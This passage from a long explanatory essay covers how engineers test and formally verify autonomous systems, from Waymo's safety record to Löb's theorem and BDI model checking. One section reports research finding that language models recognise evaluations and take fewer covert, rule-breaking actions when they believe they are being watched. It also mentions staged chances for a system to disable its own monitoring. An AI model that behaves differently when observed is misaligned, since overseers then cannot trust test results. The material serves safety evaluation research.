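Other programs search for failures by adjusting the weather, traffic or timing towards whatever nearly caused a crash last time. This can uncover faults quickly. But if the search finds nothing, the rule of three does not apply, because the program did not choose its tests at random from real use.

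### Counting what engineers already know

Bayesian statistics can combine test results with earlier evidence, such as a proof, a design review or the record of a similar system. Suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that their software has no dangerous fault, and a 10% chance that it has one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. A faulty system would survive a 10,000-hour test only 37% of the time. If the software passes, the probability that it has no fault rises to

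0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 96%.

Now suppose the possible fault causes a failure only once in 100 million hours. Passing the same test leaves the probability that the system is fault-free at 90%, because a faulty system would almost certainly have passed too. The expected failure rate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, which appears to meet aviation standards, but it comes entirely from what the engineers believed before the test.

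Testing supports only weak conclusions about reliability without strong earlier evidence. If engineers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a system that has run for t hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving another t hours. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". A proof about the decision procedure could provide better earlier evidence if its assumptions hold on the road.

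### 271 million miles without a driver

Waymo's safety record is the strongest evidence that testing still works for autonomous systems. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes per million miles with Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

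| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The injury rates correspond to about 180 crashes for Waymo's cars, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gap, so the main uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Even if the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, its cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes.

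An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million driverless miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) adds that the data ran from 2021 to 2024 and that Waymo did worse than people in one city, Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. Both results can be correct, because the institute studied an earlier period and counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, including those without injuries.

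Waymo's total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths. Waymo considers its mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately. It also combines the miles driven by many versions of its software, because each version alone has too few, and it relies on a separate safety review to approve each new release. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that the service as a whole has prevented injuries on city streets, but weaker evidence about the software the cars run today.

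### The construction closures

The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, but its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. In June 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 4,000 cars for a software update. Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, counts more than a dozen incidents before the recall. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that in some of them, cars drove past ramp-closure signs.

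Waymo later resumed freeway rides. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Starting 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department's statement, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, refers to "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite measures taken after similar incidents in May.

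Waymo also paused its freeway rides in other states. It told Paoletto (2026) that the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and might not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

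These incidents are consistent with the crash figures. An overall crash rate is the sum, across all kinds of situations, of how often each one occurs multiplied by how often it leads to a crash. Suppose a car meets a closure once in a million miles, enters it every time, and injures someone one time in 100. That would raise Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, an increase of about 1.5%, even though the car would endanger construction workers at every closure where they were present.

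*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, similarly argues that average failure rates can hide "risk hot-spots", including risks that shift from one group of people to another. Regulators therefore have reason to restrict even cars with a good average record. The closures also illustrate the trouble with the statistical assumptions. The three cars that entered one closure were probably not three independent trials, and the software update in June did not end the problem.

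### Right once and right every time

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly when it gets one try at each. If it always fails on the same 3%, it will still answer 97% correctly all five times when given five tries. But if it has an independent 3% chance of error on each try at any question, it will answer only about 86% (0.97⁵) correctly all five times. One try per question therefore gives a fair estimate of the average error rate but is a poor guide to which questions the model answers reliably.

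Small error rates compound when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If each decision has a 97% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that 50 decisions in a row are all right is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%.

### When the system can recognise a test

Waymo measured its crash rates in actual service, but developers test language models before release, usually with invented tasks, and the models can often tell that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Today's models are considerably more capable, so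 the figure may well be higher now, although developers can make their tests more realistic.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is evidence that it can. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they were aware of being evaluated than when they were not. The study relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which is not always a reliable guide to their aims.

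The effect on the rule of three is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining n × (1 − a) tests reveal how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If a model passes 3,000 tests without recognising any of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit is 1 in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no limit, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. Testers rarely know what share of the tests a model recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

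Testers can make it harder for a system to recognise a test by basing the test on records of real use. No such records exist for situations that have not yet arisen, such as a system's first real opportunity to disable its own monitoring. Testers have to stage those situations, and a staged opportunity to disable monitoring is among the easiest tests to recognise.

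## The argument for verifying the decision procedure, and its logical limits

Testers cannot stage every situation that an autonomous system will meet, and model checkers need a model of those situations. Engineers could instead analyse how the system chooses its actions, and rely on that analysis when something new happens. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it is hard to see what other guarantee there could be for a machine with general intelligence.

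### From the toaster to Deep Blue

The argument starts with a toaster. Its designer pictured bread, worked out what the heating element would do to it, and built the machine for that case. The purpose of making toast exists only in the designer's mind and is not represented in the machine, so cloth put in the toaster may catch fire. Nuclear engineers similarly list the events that could occur in a reactor, such as a failed valve or a rising core temperature, and design it so that none of them leads to a catastrophe.

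The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not use this approach. Chess has far too many positions to store a good move for each one. Even if they could have done so, the stored moves would have been no better than the programmers' own chess, and none of the programmers could have beaten Kasparov. Instead, they wrote a program that searched for strong moves, which meant they could no longer predict which moves it would make.

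They could still predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this a "non-local" criterion because it concerns the distant consequences of a move. Anybody can check a local criterion, such as "castle within the first ten moves", by watching the moves.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, makes the same observation about Watson, IBM's quiz-show program, and the game-playing program AlphaZero. He also offers a general proof that no one can predict all the decisions of a more intelligent system. Anyone who could would be able to make those decisions too, and would therefore be just as intelligent, which is a contradiction. At most, this rules out predicting every decision, since even a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move when it has only one legal move.

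Bostrom and Yudkowsky then move from chess to systems that act in many different settings, including some that no human has encountered. They compare describing safe behaviour to describing how people feed themselves. People do millions of different things to get food, and no short list covers them all. There may be no short list of safe actions either. A rescue robot might have to push someone out of the way of a falling beam, so even a rule as sensible as "never push a person" would sometimes be wrong.

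The specification therefore has to mention consequences, such as "choose an action that will not harm people". Designers can build this into a system only if it predicts the consequences of its own actions, which a toaster cannot do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that "we must verify what the system is trying to do". Engineers might do so by inspecting the design and confirming that the system looks for harmless actions, without knowing which ones it will find.

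They admit that this puts the engineer in an awkward position, like that of an aircraft designer who does not know how the plane will fly but promises that it is very safe. The promise has value only if the verification procedure behind it never classifies an unsafe system as safe.

Verifying the decision procedure also weakens the requirement. The original requirement was that the action will not harm people, but engineers can establish from the design only that the system chooses actions it predicts will not harm people. If a prediction is wrong, an action can meet the weaker requirement and still harm someone.

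### Knowing and unknowing danger

Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this weaker requirement in *Verifying autonomous systems* for two reasons. First, no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can say for certain what an action will do. Second, people judge one another in the same way. They regard someone as behaving safely if that person considers all the available information and competently makes the safest choice they can see.

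Aircraft certification already relies on a similar judgement. Safety analysts usually assume, with little further examination, that a pilot who has the right information and abilities will try to keep the aircraft safe. Engineers have to assume this about a pilot, but they can check it in a program whose beliefs and intentions are explicit data.

What they check is a belief-relative property, a requirement on what an agent chooses given what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give this example:

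B(φ → F bad) → ¬I(φ).

B stands for "the agent believes", I for "the agent intends" and F, as before, for "eventually". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ.

This separates two kinds of accident that may look the same from outside. If the pylon-inspection drone crashes because a faulty sensor reported a full battery, it causes the danger unknowingly, and its decision procedure may be sound. It causes the danger knowingly if it takes off after correctly recording that the battery is nearly empty and that the flight will end in a crash. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider the second case the most important to rule out, partly because few safeguards can protect people from a robot that deliberately does harm. A proof of the formula rules out the second case but not the first.

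The comparison with people offers limited reassurance, because people are also responsible for finding things out. A driver who never checks the mirror may not know that a cyclist is alongside, but most people would still blame the driver for turning into the cyclist. The formula contains no such duty, so even a toaster satisfies it, because a toaster has no beliefs about danger. Fisher, Dennis and Webster therefore want a separate analysis of how accurate and reliable the agent's beliefs are, which their article does not attempt.

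The formula also covers only definite beliefs. A drone that puts the chance of a crash at 30% does not believe that it will crash, so the formula allows it to take off. The authors name probability as the most important extension. They would like to prove that an agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options.

The idea soon spread beyond specialists in agent programming. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out a research agenda that more than 8,000 people supported by signing an open letter. The paper points out that programmers define the correctness of ordinary software relative to a known machine, whereas a robot's designers know its surroundings only partly. For robots, it suggests verifying that the system "acts correctly given the knowledge that it has", citing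 work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues.

Russell and colleagues also explain that a verified agent can still go wrong if the assumptions about its environment are false or if its requirements are a poor statement of what people want. In their example of a poor requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its dirt container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. Its beliefs are true and it chooses correctly for that requirement, so a perfect proof about its decisions would not reveal the problem. Nobody can prove that the requirement itself is right either, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

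The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) repeats the suggestion to verify a system relative to its knowledge, but warns that this puts a "much stronger onus" on the specification. One likely reason is that a model of the environment can reveal a bad requirement as well as a bad decision. An engineer who simulated the vacuum cleaner in a room would soon notice it collecting the same dirt repeatedly.

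### What chess leaves out

Deep Blue is a favourable example for this argument. The rules of chess are exact and define what counts as winning. The program always had the position of every piece, and a move had no effects beyond those in the rules. A rescue robot has none of these advantages. If it wrongly treats a wall as supporting nothing, it may pull the wall down to reach a survivor and bury them.

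Even in chess, checking that a system aims to win does not show that it plays well enough to do so. Deep Blue could rarely search to the end of a game, so it scored the positions it could reach and chose moves that led to high scores. An earlier version lost a six-game match to Kasparov by 4 to 2 in 1996, and an improved version won the 1997 match by 3½ to 2½. Both versions were designed to win, so an inspector who checked only the aim would have approved both, and would have needed actual games to tell which was good enough.

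Chess programs are also unusually easy to test. Games take few resources to run, their results are indisputable, and a practice game poses the same kind of problem as a championship game. Few of these advantages apply to a self-driving car or a rescue robot, so evidence of competence is harder to get for these systems, whose aims matter more than winning at chess.

The argument also assumes that engineers can identify a system's aim from its design. They could do this with Deep Blue because people wrote its search and most of its scoring rules. It is much harder with a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training.

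Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason to verify decisions when nobody can list the right actions beforehand. But a proof about what a system is trying to do needs to come with evidence that the system is competent and has accurate beliefs.

### Why no checker works for every program

Even if engineers can read every line of a system's code, they cannot build a tool that correctly determines for every program whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning properties that depend only on the outputs it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

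The theorem does not apply to facts about the code itself. For example, a checker can easily decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. But *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that safety concerns what a system does, not its source code.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove the result for harm. Like the proof about hybrid automata, theirs relies on Turing's theorem that no method can tell whether any given program eventually stops. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm that does two things:

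1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. When T has finished, it does something that harms people.

HaltHarm's first step harms nobody, and its second happens only if T stops on I, so HaltHarm is harmful exactly when T stops. Running a perfect harm checker on HaltHarm would therefore determine whether T stops, for any T and I. No program can do this in every case, so there is no perfect harm checker. Replacing the second step with some other behaviour gives a proof of Rice's theorem for other properties.

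Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. Their definition of containment requires a control program to block the machine whenever running it would harm people and to let it run otherwise. They assume that the machine could run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world. Under that assumption, containment requires the perfect harm checker, so no algorithm can achieve it in every case. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, but argue that a machine built to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way.

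*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, points out that Rice's theorem rules out any single procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also design a program to be easy to verify. CSER sees no reason why even a very capable AI would need to run arbitrary programs.

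Pearson (2016) raised a similar objection to an early version of the paper. Alfonseca replied that he did not think it feasible to ensure that a superintelligent AI would never cause harm. He may be right, but this is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from the theorem.

CSER's reply could go further, because even a program that runs arbitrary programs can be proved to have certain properties. Russell and colleagues mention seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other software on a computer can do. Its developers proved that it meets a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The proof covers only the kernel, so it holds whatever software users run, including software whose behaviour nobody can predict.

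A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It can return either "proved safe" or "don't know", and engineers can refuse to run anything in the second group. They will reject some harmless programs, but if the checker's proofs are valid, they will not run a program that violates the specification. Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes this solution because it requires the control program to allow every harmless program. They conclude that practical methods must accept some error rate, however small, but with a cautious checker, the errors can all be rejections of harmless programs.

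Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, also conclude that safety should come from a system's architecture, since no one can check it afterwards in an arbitrary model. They propose building AI systems that always stop after finitely many steps. Engineers could then check any single input by running the program on it in isolation, but they still could not always check every possible input. For example, a program could take a number n, run another program T for n steps, and output a harmful command if T has stopped by then. This program always stops, but to know whether any value of n produces the harmful command, one must know whether T ever stops. Designers would therefore have to limit the inputs as well as the running time.

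Real computers have finite memory, so in principle an exhaustive search could settle every question about them. The obstacle is then state explosion rather than undecidability, since one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses results of both kinds to argue that general guarantees are out of reach. It cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all of a system's inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program, and NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. NP-hard means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

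The paper also lists model checking of linear temporal logic among the hard problems. In the worst case it is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but the symbolic checker NuSMV verified the pylon drone's policy in under a second. Worst-case results show that any given verifier will fail on some systems, but they do not show that a system designed for verification will be one of them.

### Trusting a successor

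Proof faces a different problem when the verifier is an AI system that is trying to improve its own code or build a replacement. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in a proof system T (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that the action is safe. It is considering a more intelligent successor that would also use T and follow the same rule.

The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because it cannot predict them. Yampolskiy describes this as Vinge's Principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge: an agent that designs a more intelligent agent has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the new agent will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position. The agent therefore needs a general statement about every possible action a:

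if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement P, a system like T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P, even though that conditional seems to express only ordinary confidence in T. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore cannot show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove that statement.

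If T could prove the general statement, then by Löb's theorem it could prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones, and the successor's rule would exclude nothing. If T proves only true statements, it cannot prove the general statement, so the agent has no grounds in T for approving the successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself.

Löb's proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Write Prov(X) for "T proves X", and suppose that T proves Prov(P) → P. Logicians can construct a sentence S that T treats as equivalent to Prov(S) → P. T can then reason as follows:

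1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves Prov(S).
2. S and Prov(S) together imply P, so T proves P. This establishes Prov(S) → Prov(P).
3. By assumption Prov(P) → P, and therefore Prov(S) → P.
4. That last formula is equivalent to S, so T has now proved S. It can therefore prove Prov(S), and from these two it proves P.

If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then "if T proves P, then P" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore includes, as a special case, Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

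In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to a sequence of agents, each of which has to prove that building the next one serves its goal (discussed in Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, 2014). Researchers call the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Russell and colleagues included it in their long-term priorities and wrote that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome it.

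People can still verify an AI system despite this obstacle. Someone who is confident in T can add "whatever T proves is true" as a new axiom, and the stronger system can approve an agent that uses T. An AI agent could do the same, but its successor would have to use a weaker system than its own. An agent that starts with T plus ten such axioms, each covering the system before it, can approve a successor with nine, and so on. After ten generations, the successor has only T and can approve only agents that use a weaker system.

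### Ways round Löb's theorem

Several proposals try to avoid this loss of strength. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each produces an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of strength. Weaver's own approach adds the notion of a statement being "assertible", which is weaker than being true. An agent can affirm that whatever its successor proves is assertible. This does not guarantee that the successor's actions will be safe, because a statement can be assertible without being true.

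*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief instead. It describes agents that never believe contradictions, but do not always know what they know and lack general confidence in their own beliefs. Löb's theorem no longer follows, because its proof needs a system that, whenever it proves a statement, can also prove that the statement is provable (step 1 above). This may be a realistic description of people, but it is less helpful for a machine that searches for proofs in ordinary arithmetic, which has this property whether or not the designers want it.

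The forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* changes what an agent has to prove before it accepts a successor. Agent X accepts a successor Y if it can prove that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X, where "losing" means reaching some forbidden outcome. X can always accept a copy of itself, because nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. If X does not lose immediately, neither does Y, so X cannot lose at its next step by handing over to Y. The same argument applies to every later step. Only an outside observer who already believes that the proof system is sound can conclude from this that X never loses, but X itself never has to prove soundness.

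Using probability is another way to avoid the problem, because Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that only needs to consider an action likely to be good. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. They study agents that maximise expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

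Their simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its future actions does not need to trust anyone.

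They therefore prove a similar result for an agent that decides one situation at a time and does not know its future choices. The proof needs five assumptions. One is that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. Another, roughly, is that the agent can estimate how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even with all five assumptions, the agent might modify itself if it sees no difference in value between doing so and not. The theorem also applies whatever the agent values, so an agent with harmful aims would preserve them too.

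All of these methods still need accurate beliefs about the world. Hibbard argues that an agent has to assume some prior probabilities about its environment, and that its proofs about that environment are therefore no more reliable than statistical estimates.

Some programs already rewrite their own code without a prior proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues describe coding agents that edit themselves and build on the versions that score best on programming benchmarks. This approach assumes that high-scoring versions lead to better successors, but Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between a version's score and the quality of its successors. Löb's theorem does not obstruct these agents, because they choose successors by testing them, but a benchmark score does not prove what a successor will do on other tasks.

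## Proving that an agent never chooses what it believes is harmful

An engineer must identify a system's aims before proving anything about them. This is easiest in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, because its beliefs, goals and plans are stored as readable data. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and their colleagues have built tools that run such an agent's program on every combination of information its sensors could report and check its decisions against its beliefs.

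### How a BDI agent decides

The BDI model began as a philosophical account of how people make decisions. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) describes the version programmers use. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the goals it would like to achieve, and intentions are the ones it has committed to pursuing. Desires may conflict, but *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) notes that intentions must be consistent. A robot can want both to search another room and to save its battery, but it cannot commit to both if the search would drain the battery. In these programs, "the agent believes X" means only that the program has stored X or can derive it.

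Gwendolen is a BDI language designed for verification. A programmer writes plans with three parts: a trigger, such as a new goal or belief; a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs; and a body, which lists the steps to take. Dennis and colleagues use it to program a simple rescue robot that searches a grid for at most one buried person. Its goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. In plain words, its plans are:

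| Trigger | Guard | Body |
|---|---|---|
| goal: leave | it has no position yet | record a position on an unchecked square and move there |
| goal: leave | it is on a square and sees nobody | mark the square empty and, if any are unchecked, go to another |
| goal: leave | it sees a person on its square | record "found" |
| new belief: found | it is on a square | tell a second robot where the person is and record "can leave" |
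| goal: leave | it believes the whole area is empty | record "can leave" |

The agent repeats a reasoning cycle. Suppose the robot is on the second square of a 3 by 3 grid and has marked the first one empty.

1. It reads its sensor, which detects nobody.
2. It updates its beliefs, which still include no sighting of a person.
3. It selects an intention. It has only one, which is to reach a state in which it can leave.
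4. It selects a plan whose trigger and guard both match, in this case the plan for a square where it sees nobody.
5. It carries out the body: it marks the second square empty, records that it is on the third, and tells the motors to go there.

In step 5 the robot records its new position before it has moved, and it never checks whether it got there. If its wheels jammed, it would mark all nine squares empty without leaving the first. Dennis and colleagues did this to keep the example simple, and they warn that it would be dangerous in practice.

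### Checking the program itself

Remote Agent's code had to be turned into a model before SPIN could check it. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) avoids that step by checking the program the agent will run. It extends Java PathFinder, a model checker from NASA's Ames Research Center.

Fisher and Dennis explain in *Verifiable Autonomy* that Java PathFinder runs Java programs on a special virtual machine, which records every choice made during a run and can then go back to an earlier choice and try another option. Meanwhile, a second component follows the automaton for the negated requirement, as in ordinary model checking, and reports any run that the automaton accepts.

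For the search robot, a small piece of code replaces the sensor and randomly returns "person" or "nobody" each time the robot looks. AJPF explores what happens after each result. The check therefore covers every sequence of results the sensor could return, so it needs no model of the rubble or the sensor.

Dennis and colleagues used this method to check the requirement

G(B leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty)).

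Here ∨ means "or". At every moment, if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. AJPF found no run that broke the requirement. The table shows how the work grew with the size of the grid.

| Grid | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 52 | 31 seconds |
| 4 by 4 | 87 | 1 minute 38 seconds |
| 5 by 5 | 132 | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 6 by 6 | 187 | 14 minutes 6 seconds |

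The number of states rises less than fourfold from the smallest grid to the largest, but the time rises 27-fold. Dennis and colleagues attribute this to the way Gwendolen computes which squares are unchecked and whether the area is empty, not to the model checker.

They also proved that if the robot never sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has been on every square. The proof used 13 states and took 14 seconds. The robot with jammed wheels would satisfy this property too, so proving that a robot really finds the person requires further assumptions about its sensors and motors.

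The robot's map can cause a similar problem. The program concludes that the area is empty when every square on its map is marked empty. If the map leaves out a room, the robot can believe that the building is empty and leave without entering that room, and the requirement still holds.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and actions

AJPF's requirements use ordinary temporal logic plus five operators. Its symbol for a goal is G, but the table uses "Goal" because G already stands for "always".

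| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(a, f) | agent a has stored f as a belief or can derive it from its program's rules |
| Goal(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| I(a, f) | f is one of a's goals, and a has selected a plan for achieving it |
| A(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, and a performed it |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment that the agent senses, which may be simulated |

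With the intention operator, engineers can prove that an agent tries to do something even if it may not succeed. In the rescue example, the second robot lifts rubble off the person, but there is no guarantee that the rubble will ever be clear. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved only that if the robot believes there is a person at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes they are already free. The check explored 41 states in 23 seconds.

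### "Believes not bad" and "does not believe bad"

The usual safety requirement is G(¬bad), meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with G(B ¬bad), meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They describe this as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is actually the weaker requirement G(¬B bad).

Requiring that an agent not believe there is danger is weaker than requiring it to believe there is none. The two requirements differ when the agent has no belief either way. Suppose the danger is a gas leak. A robot that has tested the air and found no gas meets both requirements, and a robot that has detected gas meets neither. A robot whose programmer never thought of gas has no belief about leaks, so it meets the weaker requirement in any building, whatever it does. It fails the stronger one because it does not believe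 that the air is clear.

A programmer can undo the advantage of the stronger requirement with a single rule, such as "if there is no belief that gas is present, conclude that the air is clear". The robot without a gas sensor would then meet both requirements. Gwendolen programs do use missing beliefs in this way, as in the search robot's rule for an empty area. An engineer therefore needs to know both whether the agent holds a belief in safety and where that belief comes from.

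AJPF's belief operator accepts only a single positive statement, so the stronger requirement needs a belief with a name such as "safe". Dennis and colleagues used one for a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. They proved

G(A accelerate → B safe),

which means that whenever the car's last action was to accelerate, it believes that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The check took 7,127 states and just under 7 minutes. An agent that never formed the belief "safe" could not accelerate at all without breaking this rule, so ignorance makes it cautious.

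The operator's limits also affect the rule that an agent never intends what it believes will lead to something bad, B(φ → F bad) → ¬I(φ). AJPF cannot check it in this general form, because the belief is about a future consequence. Engineers have to check particular cases. For the pylon-inspection drone, one case might be

G(B flight_unsafe → ¬I fly).

This rule works only if the program can derive "flight_unsafe" when it should. Suppose the drone has stored that its battery is at 3% and that the flight needs 20%, but has no code for comparing the two figures. It has the information to recognise the danger, but by AJPF's definition it does not believe that the flight is unsafe, so it can take off without breaking the rule.

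The general rule also cannot guide the agent when every available plan would lead to some harm. It forbids them all, so the agent needs a ranking of harms to choose between them.

### Faults in a satellite's plans

The search robot is simple enough that a careful reader can check it from its table of plans. A satellite control program was a harder test for AJPF because Dennis and colleagues had not originally written it with verification in mind. Satellites in low orbit need some autonomy because they circle the Earth in about 90 minutes and are in view of a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass.

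Each satellite had to take up a position in a formation and deal with broken thrusters on the way. Every thruster had two fuel lines, so the agent could switch to the second if the first burst. A separate program turned measurements such as fuel pressure into simple statements like "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues read that program's code to list the statements that might reach the agent, and AJPF then supplied them in different combinations.

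The table gives some of the results. The proofs for a single satellite assume that the agent receives a flight plan when it asks for one, and that following the plan leads it to believe it is in position. The proofs for the leader, a program that assigns positions to four satellites, assume that each satellite reports back once it is in position.

| Situation | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
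| One satellite, no failures | it eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 12 seconds |
| One satellite, one thruster that can break but is always repairable | the same | 2,754 | 9 minutes |
| One satellite, three thrusters that can break | it eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Leader changing the formation | whenever it believes the satellites form a square, it eventually believes they form a line | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

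Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove the stronger result in the second row for all three thrusters, but the automaton was too large to build in a reasonable time.

The program had already run on a physical test rig and in simulations where another program inserted hardware failures. Model checking still exposed gaps in the plans. For example, the agent had no plan for what to do if it learned of a broken thruster after abandoning the manoeuvre, or if a thruster broke again just after a repair. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases.

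*Verifying autonomous systems* describes another bug. When a fuel line bursts, the escaping fuel can push the satellite off its path, so the agent has to switch lines and work out a new route. If it received a message to go to a different position while doing this, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to go to two places at once. The researchers found the bug when they failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get onto its path.

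The agent was pursuing two incompatible destinations, so this bug was in the decision procedure itself, unlike the errors that SPIN found in Remote Agent. Each destination made sense separately, so an engineer reading the plans one at a time could easily miss the bug.

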